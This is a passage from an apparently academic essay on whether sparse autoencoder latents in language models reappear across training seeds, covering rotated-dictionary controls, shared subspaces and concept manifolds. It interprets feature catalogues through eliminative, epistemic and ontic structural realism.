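| Pythia 70M, k = 64 | 8,192 | A match in both of two other SAEs, by written direction | 64% |
| Pythia 70M, k = 128 | 8,192 | The same | 56% |
| Pythia 70M, k = 256 | 8,192 | The same | 3% |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because the tests and the sizes of the SAEs differ. Failed training partly explains the result for k = 256, where 69 per cent of the latents never fired. But even among those that fired, only about 16 per cent were stable. Each of the three studies also trained all its SAEs on the data in the same order, which probably makes matches more common.

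The stability of latents also depends on the SAE's design. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, a ReLU SAE trained with a penalty on large strengths had 81 per cent stable latents and almost no unstable ones, but it explained 83 per cent of the variation in GPT-2's activations, compared with 89 per cent for the TopK SAE. Researchers may therefore have to choose between a catalogue whose entries another run would reproduce and one that describes the activations more accurately.

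They may be able to avoid this choice by combining several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from different SAEs, removed near duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the latents most likely to reappear. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents.

A latent's label can score highly even if the latent doesn't reappear in another SAE. In one of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, a latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting where the latent fires, but the latent's cosine similarity with its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 that had random weights and so had learned nothing. Hardly any latents were stable, yet some latents' labels scored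 highly. Stability is therefore better evidence than a label's score that a latent reflects something the network has learned.

### A rotated dictionary

Lim and colleagues found that a latent was more likely to return if its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary were close to it. This could have been a side effect of how densely the directions are packed, so as a control they rotated one SAE's dictionary by a random amount and left the other unchanged.

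Such a rotation keeps every cosine within the dictionary but moves its directions away from the old ones. For example, turning (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) by 180 degrees gives (−1, 0) and (−0.6, −0.8), which match neither original because all the cosines between old and new are negative. In the 512 dimensions of Pythia 70M, almost any rotation leaves no matches, because two random directions are usually nearly perpendicular. Lim and colleagues found no match above 0.7 in any of their rotated dictionaries. When they counted the closest matches as stable anyway, closeness to neighbours predicted stability no better than chance.

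The control also separates abstract from concrete structure. The rotated dictionary has the same cosines between latents as the original, and so the same abstract structure, but it has lost its relation to the network because the activations did not rotate with it. When researchers change the seed, they therefore recover particular directions in the network, not just a pattern of angles. A catalogue that listed only the cosines would describe the rotated dictionary just as well, although that dictionary would be useless for reconstructing the network's activations.

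Matched latents also tend to fire on the same tokens. When k was 64 or 128, the typical correlation between the activation strengths of a stable latent and its match was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the next-best match. Lim and colleagues did not test whether matched latents have the same effects on the network's output.

### Different latents in the same space

When a latent has no match in a new SAE, the new SAE may have divided the same part of activation space differently. Suppose one SAE learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (0.67, −0.67, 0.33), (0.33, 0.67, 0.67) and (0.67, 0.33, −0.67). No cosine between the two sets is higher than 0.67, so every latent fails the test. Yet the directions within each set are at right angles to one another, and both sets span the same three-dimensional space.

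Gerasimov and colleagues think that something like this happens with many unstable latents. Measured by effective rank, these latents spread over about 59 to 65 per cent of the available dimensions of activation space, compared with about 80 per cent for stable latents. The part of the space that accounts for the unstable latents in one SAE accounts for those in the other SAEs almost as well. This agreement is looser than in the example, because the shared part is more than half of the space.

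To test the explanation, Gerasimov and colleagues created artificial activations from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. They placed 20 of the directions in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. Latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs agreed on the plane itself much better than chance. The experiment shows that a shared plane is enough to produce instability, but not that every unstable latent in a language model arises this way.

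Unstable latents also contribute less to the reconstruction of GPT-2's activations. Removing them hardly affected it, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to allow for how rarely the unstable ones fire. The labels of unstable latents mention fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation more often than those of stable latents. For example, the word "substring" appears in 39 per cent of the labels for unstable latents and 11 per cent for stable ones.

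SAEs trained on different amounts of data can perform almost equally well and still have mostly different latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. For Gemma 2 2B, the SAE trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million, but only 2 per cent of its latents closely matched those of the larger run. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did.

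Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the latents will eventually match if several conditions hold. One condition is that all the best possible SAEs have the same latents, apart from their order. This fails if different sets of directions within a plane work equally well. In that case, more data will not determine which set is right.

### Shapes that several latents share

Some concepts form curved shapes in activation space, as the days of the week do in GPT-2. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) call these shapes manifolds in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, and they found others in Llama 3.1 8B, including a line for temperatures and a spiral for years. SAEs usually cover a manifold with many latents, each of which fires on part of it. In the spiral of years, some latents fire on a particular final digit and others carry information about the decade, so we need both kinds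 to locate 1987.

Bhalla and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with different designs. The directions of their latents agreed only weakly, and their firing patterns on random text agreed only slightly better. On texts about a particular manifold, such as the days of the week, the SAEs agreed strongly on how the points were arranged. The researchers concluded that SAEs share the geometry but "not the features themselves".

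This agreement is less surprising than it sounds because, as Bhalla and colleagues point out, an SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry. SAEs of different designs also assume different things about what a latent should be, so we would expect their latents to differ more than those of SAEs that differ only in their seeds.

The result still matters for catalogues, because an entry for a single latent may be hard to understand without the others that cover the same manifold. If the entry lists neighbours by cosine similarity, it may omit them. In Bhalla and colleagues' tests on colours, days and temperatures, cosine similarity failed to show which latents belonged to the same manifold. Measures of how the latents fire together worked much better.

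### Two readings of a catalogue

We can read a catalogue of features as a record of relations whose items are dispensable, or as a record of real items that we know through their relations. Culcu similarly distinguishes eliminative structuralism, which holds that entities are merely nodes in a structure, from non-eliminative structuralism, which holds that entities exist but their positions define them.

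The stable latents are some evidence that the catalogue lists real items. About half of the latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment reappeared in almost every run, and these accounted for most of the reconstruction. It would be a strange coincidence if so many starting points led to the same directions without anything in the network to explain it.

The method could still partly explain why some latents are stable. In Leask and colleagues' imagined network, for example, every large SAE might learn "blue square" even though the network does not use it. The copy of GPT-2 with random weights shows that the method alone does not produce many stable latents, but a biased method applied to a trained network might still produce some. To find out, researchers would have to check whether the network's later layers use a latent's direction.

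The unstable latents and the manifolds seem to favour the view that the items in a catalogue are dispensable. If two SAEs describe the same plane or loop with different latents, it makes no important difference which set a catalogue lists. But this only shows that we can do without those latents, not that there are no items at all. The loop for the days of the week consists of distances between activations for particular texts, and both remain if we discard the SAE. A moderate ontic structural realist can accept this more easily than someone who wants to eliminate objects.

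Instability also does not show that the network has no definite features in the shared space. In the artificial data, the 20 directions in the plane were real, because Gerasimov and colleagues had put them there, but separate SAEs learned different directions. A researcher who saw only the SAEs would know the plane but not the real directions in it. This resembles the position that epistemic structural realists describe, except that the ignorance was not permanent, because Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered the hidden directions by grouping examples on which only one unstable latent was active.

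The two readings suit different entries in the catalogue. Worrall advised believing in whatever survives a change of theory, which in the history of light was a set of equations. When researchers change the random seed, some individual latents survive, as do shared subspaces. A catalogue could help readers distinguish these cases by recording how often each latent reappears across seeds.

Paulo and Belrose prefer to see an SAE as giving a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a list of the features that the network truly uses. This is close to what Culcu calls structural idealism, the view that people impose structures on experience to organise and predict it. Structural idealism is right about choices such as the size of the dictionary. But once someone has chosen an SAE, nobody decides whether one of its latents fires on "coffin", so a catalogue entry can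 be wrong about that, as the coffee label was.

Of the five papers in Culcu's 2025 survey, three were structural idealist, one was eliminative and one was non-eliminative. None was structural realist, but that could easily be chance. Even if three in ten papers in the field were structural realist, a random sample of five would include none about 17 per cent of the time. The sample was also not random, since Culcu chose papers partly because they were understandable without specialist knowledge. The papers deal with subjects such as interpretability in general and explainable reinforcement learning, and none is a study of SAE features.

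### Whether "structural" adds anything to realism

An ordinary realist about a catalogue of features believes that a stable latent picks out something in the network, and that the latent's entry describes that thing's causes and effects roughly correctly. If Psillos is right that structure and nature cannot be separated, an epistemic structural realist has no reason to claim less than the ordinary realist does, and calling the catalogue's knowledge "structural" adds nothing.

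Russell's restriction to abstract structure would restore the difference, but a catalogue of features contains more than abstract structure. Its entries name particular tokens, quote particular texts and identify a direction in a particular network.

An ontic structural realist denies that features have natures of their own, while an ordinary realist can leave the question open. "Structural" therefore adds a claim in its ontic sense, but the two would still publish the same entries, since any relation one discovered would also belong in the other's catalogue.
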